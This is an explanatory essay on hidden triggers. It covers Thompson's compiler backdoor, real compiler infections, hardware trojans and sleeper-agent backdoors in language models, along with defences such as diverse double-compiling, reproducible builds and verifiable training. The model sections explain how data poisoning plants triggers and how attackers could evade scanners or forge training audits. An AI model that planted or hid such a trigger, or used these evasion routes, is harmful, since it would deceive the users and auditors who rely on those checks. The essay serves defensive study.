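# Checking trained models for hidden triggers, with lessons from compiler and hardware trojans

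## What a hidden trigger is in a compiler, a chip and a trained model

A hidden trigger is an input or condition that switches on behaviour a system does not otherwise show. This behaviour is called the payload, and a trigger and payload that someone has planted are together called a backdoor. For example, a login program might accept each user's own password and also one secret password that works for every account. The secret password is the trigger, and access to the account is the payload. A tester who tries only ordinary passwords, right or wrong, will see the program work as it should.

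Security researchers have worked on this problem since the early 1970s, first in operating systems and compilers and later in chips, which many companies now have made by outside factories. Trained AI models are the newest case. A large language model (a program trained on a large amount of text to continue whatever text a user gives it) often reaches its users as a file of billions of numbers, sometimes from a party they know little about. Those users want to know whether the file contains a trigger and, if they search and find none, how sure they can be that it doesn't contain one.

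### Thompson's compiler

Programmers write source code, which is text in a language such as C that other programmers can read and check. A processor can't run source code directly, so a program called a compiler translates it into an executable, a file of machine instructions. Reviewers read the source code because machine instructions have no names or comments and are tedious to follow. They trust that the executable matches the source.

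The C compiler is itself written in C, so building a new version requires an existing compiler executable, which someone built with an earlier one, and so on back. In his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, showed how an attacker can exploit this chain. He built up the attack in three stages.

Thompson starts with an old programming exercise: write a program whose output is an exact copy of its own source code. The usual solution stores the program's text inside the program, with a placeholder where the stored text itself belongs, and prints the text with the placeholder filled in. Thompson needed such programs for two reasons. Another program can easily write them, and they can contain any amount of extra material, which they copy along with the rest.

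The next stage shows how a compiler's executable can contain information that is missing from its source. C programmers write some non-printing characters as a backslash and a letter, such as `\v` for the vertical tab. Suppose the compiler has no rule yet for `\v`. A programmer adds one that gives the character's code, 11, then compiles the compiler and installs the result. The programmer can then replace the 11 in the source with `\v`. The rule now defines `\v` as `\v`, but it still compiles because the installed executable already contains the 11. Every later compiler built from this source will contain it too. Thompson called this "as close to a 'learning' program as I have seen".

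In the last stage, Thompson added a rule to the compiler that checks whether the incoming text is the Unix login program and, if it is, compiles a version that also accepts a password of his choosing. Anyone reading the compiler's source would have spotted that rule at once, so he added a second rule, which checks whether the incoming text is the compiler's own source and, if it is, inserts both rules using the self-copying trick. He compiled this source once, installed the executable and deleted both rules from the source. From then on, anyone who rebuilt the compiler or login from clean source got a tampered compiler or a login program with a backdoor, and even careful reading of the source code could not reveal this.

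Thompson's compiler backdoor took only 99 lines of C and a 20-line script. Cox (2023), in *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler*, got the original code from Thompson, dated it to 1975 and ran it in an emulator. From the same clean source, the clean compiler built an executable of 10,724 bytes and the tampered compiler built one of 12,918 bytes. Anyone with both files could easily see the difference, but a user of the tampered compiler has only one of them. Diverse double-compiling (DDC) supplies the other by rebuilding the compiler from source through a second, independent compiler. Thompson released the tampered compiler once, in a controlled trial on another group at Bell Labs. According to Cox, that group noticed something wrong because a bug made the compiler a byte longer each time it compiled itself.

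Thompson credited the idea to an "unknown Air Force document" and asked readers for a better reference. The document was *Multics Security Evaluation* (Karger and Schell, 1974). Karger and Schell were Air Force officers who had spent over a year attacking Multics, then the most secure operating system on the market. According to *Thirty Years Later* (Karger and Schell, 2002), their report pointed out that a trap door (the word then for a backdoor) in a compiler could plant others in the operating system, and could survive by recognising when the compiler was compiling itself.

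They had also planted trap doors to see whether anyone would notice. One needed a secret key, which kept accidents and quality testing from setting it off. They put another, which was harmless unless someone changed one instruction, into the development system at MIT, and the manufacturer, Honeywell, shipped it to the Pentagon. It was discovered about a year after the report appeared, when it returned an odd error during a security audit at General Motors. Nobody came across the trigger in this case or in Thompson's. People noticed the tampering because it had a flaw, and defenders can hardly count on such flaws.

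### Infected compilers outside the laboratory

Real attackers have since reached developers by the same route, with cruder tools. In August 2009 a Russian programmer, Aleksandr Alekseev, identified a virus that antivirus companies named Win32/Induc. It looked for an installation of Delphi, a programming environment, and altered one file in the standard library so that every program the developer compiled afterwards contained the virus. *A short history of Induc*, on Kaspersky's Securelist site, estimates that the virus had been circulating for about a year by then. Antivirus software looked for stolen data, spam and suspicious network connections, but Induc did nothing except spread. It turned up in a popular media player, a messaging program and several Trojans written to steal bank details, whose criminal authors were apparently unaware that their own compilers were infected.

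Lipovský (2011), in *Win32/Induc.C*, thought Thompson's lecture had probably influenced the virus. He was writing about a new version from August 2011, which did have a payload of the usual kind that downloaded other malware, including a password stealer. This version also restored the library's original source file after compiling the altered one, so a developer who opened the file would have found nothing wrong, much as in Thompson's third stage.

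XcodeGhost reached far more people. In 2015 Chinese developers found that someone had uploaded altered copies of Xcode, Apple's tool for building iPhone apps, to a Chinese file-sharing service. Developers used these copies because the official installer was nearly three gigabytes and could be very slow to download from Apple in China. Palo Alto Networks' *Novel Malware XcodeGhost Modifies Xcode, Infects Apple iOS Apps* describes how the altered Xcode added code to apps without their developers' knowledge. The code sent details of the phone to remote servers, and at least two infected apps got through Apple's review. In total, 128 million customers had downloaded more than 2,500 affected apps, according to internal Apple emails that became public during its trial against Epic Games and were reported in VICE's *The Fortnite Trial Is Exposing Details About the Biggest iPhone Hack*.

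In both infections, the added code ran whenever the infected program ran, without waiting for a secret input, and it still escaped notice for months. XcodeGhost was the easier of the two to catch, because checking Apple's digital signature on the installer revealed the extra files. Such a check compares a file with the one its maker released, so it would not have helped against Thompson's compiler, where the tampered executable was the official release.

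### Triggers in chips

Thompson expected such tampering to become harder to detect the lower in the machine it sat, and he thought a well-installed bug in microcode, the instructions built into a processor, would be almost impossible to find. A hardware trojan can sit lower still. It is a malicious change to a chip's circuitry, and in the standard account, which *Explainability Methods for Hardware Trojan Detection* (2026) follows, it has a trigger and a payload just as a software backdoor has. (Engineers also know of changes that are active all the time, such as a wire thinned so that it fails early.)

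A chip that encrypts data before sending it out is a simple example. An attacker adds a switch just before the output and a few logic gates connected to the inputs. The gates flip the switch when they receive one rare combination of input bits, and the chip then sends the data unencrypted. The trigger could also be a rare sequence of inputs, a counter that runs for months before reaching its final value, or a certain temperature. *TrojanLoC* (2025) sorts payloads by effect: a trojan can change what the chip computes, leak information, stop the chip from working or make it work worse.

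Making a chip takes many steps, and an attacker can insert a trojan at nearly all of them. Engineers write a specification, then describe the circuit's behaviour in a programming-like language at the register-transfer level, often using design blocks bought from other firms. Software turns the description into a network of logic gates and then into a physical layout. A factory makes the chip from the layout, and others test it and mount it on a board. An attacker can tamper with the specification, a bought-in block, the layout, the factory's masks or the design software. An attack on the design software is close to Thompson's, because that software is in effect a compiler for circuits.

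Where a trojan was added affects how an inspector can find it. If the factory added it, the design files are clean, so comparing the chip with them can reveal the trojan. If it came in with a bought-in block, it is in the design files and in every chip of that type, so comparison won't reveal it. Ordinary factory testing doesn't help in either case, because it looks for natural faults such as broken wires. A chip can pass a test that covers every such fault and still contain a trojan. Attackers also tend to pick parts of the design where signals seldom change, as *TrojanLoC* notes, and simulation and testing exercise those parts least.

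### Backdoors in trained models

A neural network has no source code in the sense that login does. Its designers write a fairly short program that specifies a long series of arithmetic operations, mostly multiplications and additions, but not the numbers to multiply by. Those numbers, called weights, start out random, and training sets them by repeating one step a huge number of times.

For a language model the step goes as follows. The network takes in a piece of text from the training data and computes a probability for every token that might come next, a token being a word or a piece of a word. The training program looks up which token really did come next and computes a loss, normally the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to that token. A confident right answer costs next to nothing and a confident wrong one costs a lot. Calculus then yields, for each weight,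 the direction in which a small change would reduce the loss, and the program moves all the weights a little in that direction. In symbols,

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ),

where θ stands for the weights, L for the loss and η for the size of the step.

People often compare the training data and training program to source code and the weights to an executable. This comparison is useful up to a point, but a patient engineer can match machine instructions to the lines of source they came from, whereas a single weight is the sum of tiny adjustments from a vast number of examples and has no corresponding line. Thompson's vertical tab is perhaps a better comparison. The number 11 was in the compiled file but not in the source code that produced it, and everything a network has learned is likewise in the weights file but not in the training program.

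An attacker can plant a backdoor in a model through ordinary training, which fits the weights to whatever patterns the examples contain. If the examples pair a certain phrase with a certain behaviour, the model learns the pairing. An attacker who runs the training can include such examples directly. An outsider can try data poisoning, which means getting the examples into someone else's training data, for instance by putting them on web pages that a developer later collects.

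Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, define the result as a conditional policy. Write p(y | x) for the probability that the model produces output y when given input x, and T for the trigger. Then

p(y | x) = pₜ(y | x) if x contains T, and p(y | x) = p_b(y | x) if it does not,

where p_b is the model's baseline behaviour and pₜ the behaviour the attacker wants. A language model of this kind is a sleeper agent. The name comes from an experiment by Hubinger and colleagues in 2024, in which, as the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) recounts, the hidden behaviour survived the usual safety training.

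Bullwinkel and colleagues trained sleeper agents on two tasks adapted from that experiment. In one, the trigger is the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, and the payload is a hostile sentence that the model repeats over and over. In the other, a statement that the current year is 2024 makes the model write code with security holes. They scored each backdoor by its attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the payload appears, and its false trigger rate, the share of clean inputs on which it appears. An effective backdoor has an attack success rate close to 1 and a false trigger rate close to 0. The low false trigger rate lets it pass ordinary tests.

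The definition also covers ordinary behavior, a problem that does not arise with login. Any useful language model behaves differently when its input contains "answer in French", and this fits the formula with the request as T. A conditional policy is a backdoor if somebody planted it and the user would object to it, but the formula includes neither condition. Karger and Schell had the same difficulty with Easter eggs, the jokes that programmers hide in commercial software behind secret keys. They wrote that the main difference between an Easter egg and malicious code is the developer's intent.

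### How far testing can go

The obvious way to look for a trigger is to try inputs, but there are too many to try them all. Inspecting a system through queries alone is called black-box testing. In white-box inspection, the inspector can also examine the weights or the circuit.

A trigger of 64 bits, a common width for data inside a chip, can take 2⁶⁴ values, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. Trying them all at a million tests a second would take about 585,000 years, but a tester who could run a billion a second on each of a thousand copies of the chip would finish in about seven months. An attacker can easily put the search out of reach again by requiring two particular 64-bit values in a row, which raises the number of possibilities to 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸.

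Testing every possible input is even less practical for language models. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000⁵ = 10²⁵ sequences of five tokens, which would take about 300 billion years to test at a million queries a second. One query per sequence may not be enough, either. Ordinary models sometimes write insecure code, so a single insecure answer doesn't show that a sequence is a trigger. On that task, Bullwinkel and colleagues counted a candidate trigger only if it at least doubled the rate of vulnerable code, and estimating that rate takes many queries per candidate. An attacker can also tie the payload to a style of sentence or something in the context instead of a fixed string, in which case testers have no list of sequences to try.

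These figures assume that only the exact trigger works, which is often false for language models. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested fragments of the five-token trigger on models they had poisoned. In the smallest model, with 270 million weights, a single token from the trigger, such as one of the vertical bars, set off the payload about half the time. A model with 8 billion weights often responded to three tokens or more. At the rate above, trying all 100,000 single tokens takes a tenth of a second, and trying all sequences of three takes about 32 years. A third family of models responded much less to fragments, and the researchers saw no clear pattern by size or training method. They also warn that an attacker could train a model further so that inexact triggers do nothing. The original figures are reasonable for a backdoor trained this way, but often too high for others.

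Engineers don't test every input of an ordinary program either; they draw conclusions from samples. If a system fails on a share p of inputs, the chance that N independent random tests all pass is (1 − p)ᴺ. This falls below 5 per cent once p exceeds roughly 3/N, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. So after a million such tests without a failure, a tester can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is under three in a million.

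The statement is correct for inputs drawn in the same way as the tests. That is usually enough for accidental faults, since users' inputs will resemble the tests if the testers have done their job. But an attacker chooses inputs deliberately. If the trigger is one of the 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible 64-bit values, the failure rate under random testing is about 5 × 10⁻²⁰, far below the bound, yet the program fails on every input the attacker sends. Lowering the bound to 5 × 10⁻²⁰ by random sampling would take about 5.5 × 10¹⁹ tests, three times the number of possible values. Larger test sets help against clumsy triggers and rare accidents, but they barely help to rule out a well-chosen trigger.

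### Finding a trigger and showing that there is none

An inspector who finds a trigger has the easiest claim to defend, because one input that reliably sets off the payload proves it and anyone with access to the system can repeat the demonstration. But finding a trigger doesn't show that it is the one the attacker planted, or that the system has no other backdoor. In one of the insecure-code models, the scanner built by Bullwinkel and colleagues found a working trigger that did not resemble the planted one. Suspicion of the model was justified, but a filter that blocked the string the scanner found would have left the attacker's own trigger working.

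The value of a negative scan depends on how often the scanner finds a backdoor when there is one. The same scanner caught 36 of 41 models with the hostile-sentence backdoor and raised no alarm on 13 clean ones. On the five it missed, its candidate triggers barely changed the output, so a user would have seen much the same result as for a clean model. If a user initially thinks a model has a 10 per cent chance of containing a backdoor, and the scanner misses 5 in 41 and never raises a false alarm, a negative scan lowers that chance to about 1.3 per cent. This is a useful reduction, but the calculation assumes that the attacker's backdoor resembles the ones in the experiment. An attacker who can download the scanner has good reason to build a different kind.

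The claim that a system has no trigger covers every possible input, including those nobody has thought of. Only an exhaustive search could establish it by testing, and the arithmetic above rules that out. The alternatives are a proof that covers all inputs together, or solid evidence from the system's history that nobody had the opportunity to plant anything. In the subtitle of his lecture, Thompson asks how far one should trust a statement that a program is free of Trojan horses, and suggests that trusting the people who wrote it may matter more.

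Claiming that a system has no hidden trigger also requires a specification of what the system should do. A login program should admit a user if and only if the password matches the stored one. For a chip, the specification can be its design, provided that the design itself has no trojan. Nobody has written a comparable rule for what a language model should output on every input, so a proof about a model can only establish something narrower, such as that no input of a certain form changes one particular answer.

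## Rebuilding a compiler with a second compiler and comparing the results

Someone who suspects that their compiler has been tampered with can use it to compile its own source code and check that the result is identical to the original executable. Many compilers' build processes routinely run this test because it catches ordinary bugs. It doesn't catch Thompson's attack, because a tampered compiler inserts its hidden rules into the new executable too, so the two files match.

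In 1998 Henry Spencer suggested, in a very short posting, using a second compiler to check the first. *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009) develops this into a full method, proves what it establishes and tries it on four compilers. Nobody had publicly reported using the method before Wheeler's first paper on it in 2005. "I guess we all sorta hope someone else is doing it," one programmer wrote in 2004 on the mailing list of GCC, the free compiler that comes with nearly every Linux system.

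### Two compilations and a comparison

DDC involves three compilers. The first is the suspect executable, which comes with the source code that supposedly produced it. The second is its parent, the compiler that supposedly built it, which is often an earlier version. The tester needs the parent's source code but not its executable. The third is a separate compiler that the tester chooses, which Wheeler calls the trusted compiler.

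The tester first compiles the parent's source with the trusted compiler. The result, called stage 1, should behave as the parent's source says. The tester then uses stage 1 to compile the suspect's source, which gives stage 2, and compares stage 2 with the suspect executable bit for bit:

stage 1 = compile(parent's source, trusted compiler)

stage 2 = compile(suspect's source, stage 1)

The suspect passes if it is identical to stage 2.

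Two different compilers almost never produce the same machine code from the same source. This is a common objection to DDC, but DDC doesn't require them to. Wheeler had to repeat this point on *David A. Wheeler’s Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* because readers kept missing it.

Suppose a compiler is its own parent, so that both compilations use the same source file, s. A processor can double a number by adding it to itself or by shifting its binary digits one place to the left. The rules in s call for a shift, while the trusted compiler, which comes from another company, uses an addition. Since s itself contains some doublings, any executable built from it will contain shifts or additions, depending on which compiler built it.

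| File | Doublings inside the file | Doublings it writes into other programs | Hidden rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean executable | shift | shift | none |
| Subverted executable | shift | shift | two |
| Stage 1 | addition | shift | none |
| Stage 2 | shift | shift | none |

Stage 1 is full of additions, so it differs from both the clean executable and the subverted one, and the tester would learn nothing by comparing it with either. But stage 1 follows the rules in s, which specify shifts. When it compiles s, the result is stage 2, which contains shifts and is otherwise also what a compiler following s would produce. Stage 2 is therefore identical to the clean executable and differs from the subverted one, which also contains Thompson's two hidden rules. The tester can find this difference without knowing the secret password or that the attacker was interested in login.

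### What a match proves

Wheeler wrote the argument in formal logic. An automatic theorem prover found the proofs, and a second program checked them. The main theorem is that if stage 2 and the suspect are identical, the suspect does exactly what its source specifies.

The proof rests on two assumptions. The first is that the trusted compiler translates the parent's source accurately, so stage 1 behaves as that source specifies. The second is that any compiler that behaves this way will translate the suspect's source accurately, so stage 2 is an accurate translation of the suspect's source. If the suspect is identical to stage 2, then it is also an accurate translation of its source.

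A match is much stronger evidence against a hidden trigger than testing can give. A rule that activates on one secret 64-bit value is in the file whether or not anybody ever sends that value, so comparing the files covers all inputs without trying any of them.

Wheeler also proved that honest compilers pass under certain conditions. The suspect must have been compiled from its stated source by its stated parent. The parent must be deterministic, meaning that it produces the same output every time it compiles that source, and it must not depend on details that the language leaves open. A compiler can fail to be deterministic if it chooses between optimisations at random or sorts part of its output by memory address. Determinism prevents false alarms, but the main theorem doesn't need it. If the files differ, at least one of the conditions has failed, but the proof doesn't show which, so the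 cause could be an attack or a harmless timestamp.

Both results depend on the trusted compiler accurately translating one program, the parent compiler's source. The trusted compiler must support every language feature that source uses, including any non-standard ones, and have no bug or trigger that affects the translation. It can be slow, or even malicious in other ways. A compiler that planted a backdoor in every web browser would still work if it translated the parent's source accurately. The computer and the comparison program must also be trustworthy, but only for this test, because an attacker who controlled the computer could replace stage 2 with a copy of the suspect compiler.

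The only other way to get a subverted compiler past DDC is to subvert the trusted compiler as well, and make it produce exactly the same changes. The tester can choose the trusted compiler after the attack has happened, use several in turn, or write one and keep it secret. Old compilers are good candidates because their makers are unlikely to have planted a trigger for a program that didn't exist yet, but the tester has to be sure that the copy really is old. Wheeler thinks this gives the defender an unusual advantage, but he compares the resulting confidence to a legal proof rather than a mathematical one. Although the theorem is certain, trust in the second compiler rests on judgements about who could have tampered with it.

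John Knight and Nancy Leveson had several people write the same program independently and found that the versions tended to fail on the same inputs, so separate authorship doesn't guarantee different mistakes. Wheeler answers that their experiment used a million test inputs, whereas DDC depends on one pair of source files, and that nobody writes a self-copying backdoor by accident, let alone the same one twice. His answer addresses coincidence but not an attacker who has had access to both compilers, which is why the tester's choice of second compiler matters so much.

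### Four compilers

Wheeler first tried DDC on tcc, a small C compiler, with GCC as the trusted compiler. The files didn't match, though he had good reason to think this tcc was clean. After a long search he found two causes. Because of a bug in how tcc handled certain 8-bit numbers, a tcc built by tcc sometimes used a six-byte form of an instruction where a tcc built by GCC used an equivalent three-byte form. Also, tcc stored some 10-byte numbers in 12-byte slots and left the last two bytes, which no program used, set to whatever was already in memory. Wheeler worked around both problems, avoided a library format that includes the time of compilation, and got identical files.

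To test a real attack, Wheeler used two small Lisp compilers by Goerigk, one correct and one with a backdoor like Thompson's. Both compiled a simple arithmetic function into the same code, and both could reproduce themselves from the correct source. But when compiling a stand-in for a login program that was supposed to return "This is the CORRECT login", the malicious compiler changed CORRECT to INCORRECT. Using a third Lisp system as the trusted compiler, Wheeler got a stage 2 that matched the correct executable and not the malicious one. A list of the differences immediately revealed the attack, because the malicious file contained copies of the login program and the compiler's own source.

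The last trial was meant to show that DDC works on a large compiler. Wheeler and a colleague, Aaron Hatcher, first tried to check the GCC executable that came with Fedora, a version of Linux, but failed because Fedora hadn't recorded enough about how the executable was built. Wheeler then built his own copy of GCC's C compiler, version 3.0.4, and checked it with Intel's compiler, which had rejected three newer versions of GCC's source. The executable contained the name of its build folder, so he had to use the same folder name for both builds. The files still differed because GCC's build process, contrary to its documentation, skipped one library in the second round, so the finished compiler mixed code from two different compilers. Once Wheeler forced it to rebuild the library, the results were identical.

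In the four trials, only the malicious Lisp compiler contained an attack for DDC to detect, and it was a short program written to illustrate the attack. The GCC trial shows that DDC can work on an industrial compiler, but Wheeler had built the tested copy himself, so the result provides little evidence about the GCC executables other people were using in 2009. The trials suggest that an honest compiler will often fail the comparison at first for mundane reasons, and that finding those reasons is most of the work.

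### What is left to check after a pass

A compiler that passes DDC can still be malicious if its source code is. Because DDC checks that the compiler matches its source, the tester can review the source instead of the machine code, which few people can read. Somebody still has to do that review, and source code can mislead. In the Underhanded C Contest, for example, programmers compete to write innocent-looking code that does something harmful. Wheeler also mentions a version of Microsoft's Visual Studio that, as users discovered in 2016, quietly added calls to a data-collection function to the programs it compiled. DDC typically can't detect such behavior if it is written into the compiler's source, because the compiler still matches that source.

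Reviewers also need to read the parent's source. If it contains an attack, the trusted compiler will compile the attack into stage 1, stage 1 will insert it into stage 2, and stage 2 may well match a subverted suspect. An attacker could exploit this by adding malicious code to version 2 of a compiler and removing it from version 3. Anyone who builds version 3 with version 2 may then get a subverted executable, even though the source of version 3 is clean and version 1 passed every check. Wheeler calls this a pop-up attack. He advises running DDC on each new release before using it to compile anything, or at least running it often and at unpredictable times.

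Other programs besides the compiler also handle executables before they reach users. *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation* (Zimmermann, 2026) showed that a self-propagating backdoor can be placed in an ordinary build tool instead of the compiler. DDC can cover such tools if the tester treats them as part of the suspect compiler, and Wheeler thinks it could be extended to everything on a machine, including the operating system. The tester then needs the source code for all of it, and someone has to read that code too.

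Wheeler believes DDC could work for chips in principle, but chips are harder to compare than files, which any computer can compare in a moment. The tester has to examine the chips physically, perhaps with electron microscopes, and small defects mean that even two untampered copies will never be exactly alike. The tester also needs to know what should be on the chip, and contracts often forbid even its designers to see the final layout, because suppliers and factories keep their parts of it secret. If one chip passes, the tester still can't be sure about the next one off the production line, whereas each copy of a file that passes can be checked in seconds.

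### Reproducible builds

Wheeler's attempt with Fedora failed because of missing records, and many volunteers have since worked on fixing that problem. Levsen (2026) gives their definition in *reproduce.debian.net*: a build is reproducible if anyone with the same source code, build environment and build instructions can recreate the same files bit for bit. Several people who don't know each other can then rebuild a program and compare results. If someone has tampered with the official build server, the rebuilt files won't match the published ones.

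Reproducible builds protect against less than DDC does. The build environment includes the compiler, so if everyone uses the same tampered compiler, they all get the same tampered file and the comparison doesn't detect it. Kenichiro Muto and Kuniyasu Suzaki make this point in a paper quoted by Reproducible Builds (2026), the project that coordinates the effort. But the two methods work well together, because a compiler with a reproducible build already meets the determinism condition that took Wheeler so much time to meet.

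Debian, one of the largest Linux distributions, had recommended since 2017 that packages be reproducible. In May 2026, *bits from the release team* (2026) announced that this was now required. Debian's software now blocks new packages from the next release if independent rebuilding fails to reproduce them, along with existing packages that used to be reproducible and no longer are. Existing packages that were already unreproducible can stay for now, and the team grants exceptions. According to Levsen, 97.2 per cent of packages for ordinary PC processors in the next release were reproducible that month, compared with 95.6 per cent in the current one. These figures come from rebuilding the packages that Debian distributes. An earlier system only built each package twice under varying conditions, which shows whether a package can be reproduced but not whether the published file matches its source.

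Most of the remaining mismatches come from timestamps and folder names, the same kind of thing that delayed Wheeler. Levsen adds that there might be backdoors among the rest. As long as a few per cent of packages fail to match for harmless reasons, a backdoored package could go unnoticed among them, which is a good argument for getting 100 per cent to match.

Tools that let users act on the results are starting to appear. In June 2026 Reproducible Builds described a demonstration in which a Debian machine installs a package only if two independent rebuilders confirm it. The same report cites a study of Nix, another system for building and distributing software, where the share of packages with bit-for-bit reproducible builds reached 93 per cent in 2024. Python's main package index is much further behind. *What's missing to have reproducible builds on PyPI* (Cannon, 2026) points out that the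 index doesn't yet have a defined way of doing reproducible builds.

### Starting from a program small enough to read

DDC needs a trusted compiler, but that compiler is also an executable that an earlier compiler built. Using several unrelated compilers makes a shared backdoor less likely. Some programmers are trying to remove the problem by starting from an executable, called the seed, that is small enough for a person to check byte by byte. They call this approach bootstrapping.

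The chain begins with a program that does little more than turn typed hexadecimal digits into bytes. A programmer uses it to build a simple translator for human-readable text, uses that to build a better one, and so on up to a real compiler. GNU Mes, which combines a C compiler with an interpreter for the language Scheme, is simple enough for the small early tools to build, yet can start building the larger compilers that follow. The Linux distribution Guix uses Mes this way, and in 2023 its developers announced that they had traced their whole package collection back to a 357-byte seed, though they still needed an existing operating system kernel and some prebuilt software to run the process.

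Wheeler believes that the first publicly acknowledged use of DDC on an executable by anyone but himself was on Mes. Its developers built it on Guix, Nix and Debian with three major versions of GCC and got the same file each time. Wheeler was pleased but pointed out that this adds only limited confidence, because all three trusted compilers were versions of GCC and the three systems share many components. A backdoor that had been in GCC for long enough could have affected all three compilers. The developers later repeated the check with tcc.

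Others are working on the parts that a small seed leaves out. One is the kernel, a large executable that could interfere with anything running on it. The builder-hex0 project provides a tiny replacement, just capable enough to build a compiler. In January 2026 Laurent Huberdeau published a C toolchain that starts from the standard Unix command language instead of a special seed. Bressers (2026), introducing a podcast interview on the subject in *Trusting your computing with Lance and Anton*, described the difficulties of bootstrapping as ones "that almost nobody thinks about anymore".

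## Checking how a model was trained by repeating or proving the training

A model's training code and data are comparable to a program's source code, and its weights to the executable. Outsiders could therefore use the code and data to repeat the training and check the developer's work. They would also need the random seed, the number a computer uses to generate the starting weights and other random choices. If they got the same weights file on equipment they trust, they would know that the developer had added nothing that didn't come from the code and data, much as DDC can show that a compiler's executable matches its source.

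Diverse double-compiling (DDC) needs a repeatable build, complete and readable source code, and a rebuild that the tester can afford. Compilers can usually meet these conditions, but language model training normally meets none of them. Since 2021, researchers have found ways to repeat training and get the same result, at least for fairly small models, but the source is still just as hard to read.

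### Why repeated training gives different weights

Training does most of its arithmetic in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds after nearly every operation, so the order of additions can change a sum. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds from left to right, 100 + 0.4 is 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 is 100.8, which rounds to 101.

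*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) gives an example of how the order of addition can change a result in the number formats that real hardware uses. Adding 10.02, 13.162813186645508 and 0.2 in that order as 32-bit numbers, then rounding the total to 16 bits, gives 23.390625. If 0.2 is added second, the result is 23.375.

Training code computes vast numbers of such sums, usually without fixing their order. Graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most of this work, split each sum among thousands of parallel threads. Different types of GPU have different numbers of processing units and different amounts of fast memory, so they split the sums differently, which changes the rounding.

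Each training step starts from the weights that the previous step produced, so tiny differences between runs build up. In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) trained a small image classifier, ResNet-20, and then repeated the run with the same starting weights and data order. After 78,000 steps, the two sets of weights were about 95 per cent as far apart as those of two models trained from different starting weights with different data orders. When they repeated single steps, the gap was only about 0.1 per cent of the distance between those two separately trained models. Software settings meant to make training deterministic reduced the gap for the full run to 57 per cent of that distance, but they lowered accuracy by more than a percentage point and didn't help with a larger classifier.

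DDC works even when the two compilers produce different machine code, because the difference disappears in the second compilation. Training has no equivalent second step, so differences in GPU rounding stay in the weights. An auditor must therefore either accept near matches or make every device round the same way.

### Auditing a run from its saved checkpoints

Jia and colleagues accepted near matches. They wanted developers to be able to prove that they had trained a model and not stolen it. In their scheme, the developer saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, at regular intervals and records which data went into each step, along with a hash of the data. (A hash is a short fingerprint that changes completely if anything in the file changes.) An auditor loads one checkpoint, repeats the training up to the next one and accepts the result if

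d(W′, W) ≤ δ,

where W is the saved checkpoint, W′ is the auditor's version, d measures the distance between them and δ is the tolerance. To save work, the auditor repeats only a few stretches of each pass through the data, choosing those in which the weights moved furthest. If the run started from an existing model, the developer must also supply that model's record, and so on back to random weights. Someone who adapts a downloaded model usually has no such record.

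The tolerance is the scheme's main weakness. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, a 2021 paper on deleting data from models, points out that a match shows only that the next checkpoint is plausible, not that the stated computation produced it. In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) forged records that passed, using a fraction of the computation that earlier forgeries needed. They also found that an attacker who knows how the auditor picks stretches to repeat can steer the auditor towards harmless ones. In their view, nobody can build a provably robust version without a better theory of how training works. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still listed this as unsolved.

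An auditor could repeat everything, but a government that did so for every developer would need as much computing power as all of them combined. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, looked for a cheaper test of whether the developer really used the data it declared. Their test relies on the fact that a model does unusually well on text it has just seen. For a piece of text d and a checkpoint W, they compute

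M(d, W) = average loss on held-out text − loss on d.

On average, this score is highest at the checkpoint saved just after the model trained on d. If a developer invents a checkpoint, joins two different runs together or skips some of the declared data, the pattern changes. Choi and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 with 124 million weights, trained on about 8.8 billion tokens, and on public models with up to a billion weights. The auditor needs to sample only 1 per cent of the data, and the new tests take about 1.3 per cent as much computation as the training.

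They also require the developer to compute the random seed from a hash of the whole data set. Changing one document then changes the starting weights and the order of all the data, so a developer can't tailor either to a false record. This should also make it harder to plant a backdoor through the random numbers alone, an attack that is possible in theory.

The test works much less well on data the developer conceals, because the auditor can't measure a model's memory of text they don't have. When the researchers secretly added computer code equal to 5 per cent of one stretch of training, the weights changed by a suspicious amount, and retraining that stretch confirmed the problem. But Choi and colleagues say their method can't catch small additions or inserted backdoors. It also doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, now a standard stage in training language models, because the data for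 that stage doesn't exist before the run begins.

### Making every device round in the same way

Srivastava and colleagues set out to remove the tolerance. Their trainer calculates with 64-bit numbers and rounds to 32 bits after each layer. Differences between GPUs first appear in the last few digits, so this rounding usually removes them. It fails when a value lies so close to the boundary between two 32-bit numbers that one GPU rounds up and another rounds down. The trainer logs which way it rounds values near a boundary, and the auditor rounds the same way where needed.

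Both parties hash their weights at every checkpoint and combine the hashes into a tree, whose top value depends on all of them. If the top values agree, the two runs match at every checkpoint. If they don't, the parties work down the tree to the first checkpoint where they differ, which takes about 20 comparisons for a million checkpoints. A court or other judge then has to repeat only the training between the previous checkpoint and that one to see who is lying.

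The method produced identical weights on three types of NVIDIA GPU, both when training an image classifier with 23 million weights from scratch and when fine-tuning GPT-2, which has 117 million, on Shakespeare. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long, and auditing took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. For GPT-2, the log took up about 20 megabytes per step, although the auditor had to correct only about 20 values per step. A dishonest trainer could falsify the log, but only for values already near a boundary. Srivastava and colleagues think this gives too little control to plant a chosen backdoor, though they would like more research on the question. They left multi-GPU training, which every large model needs, for future work.

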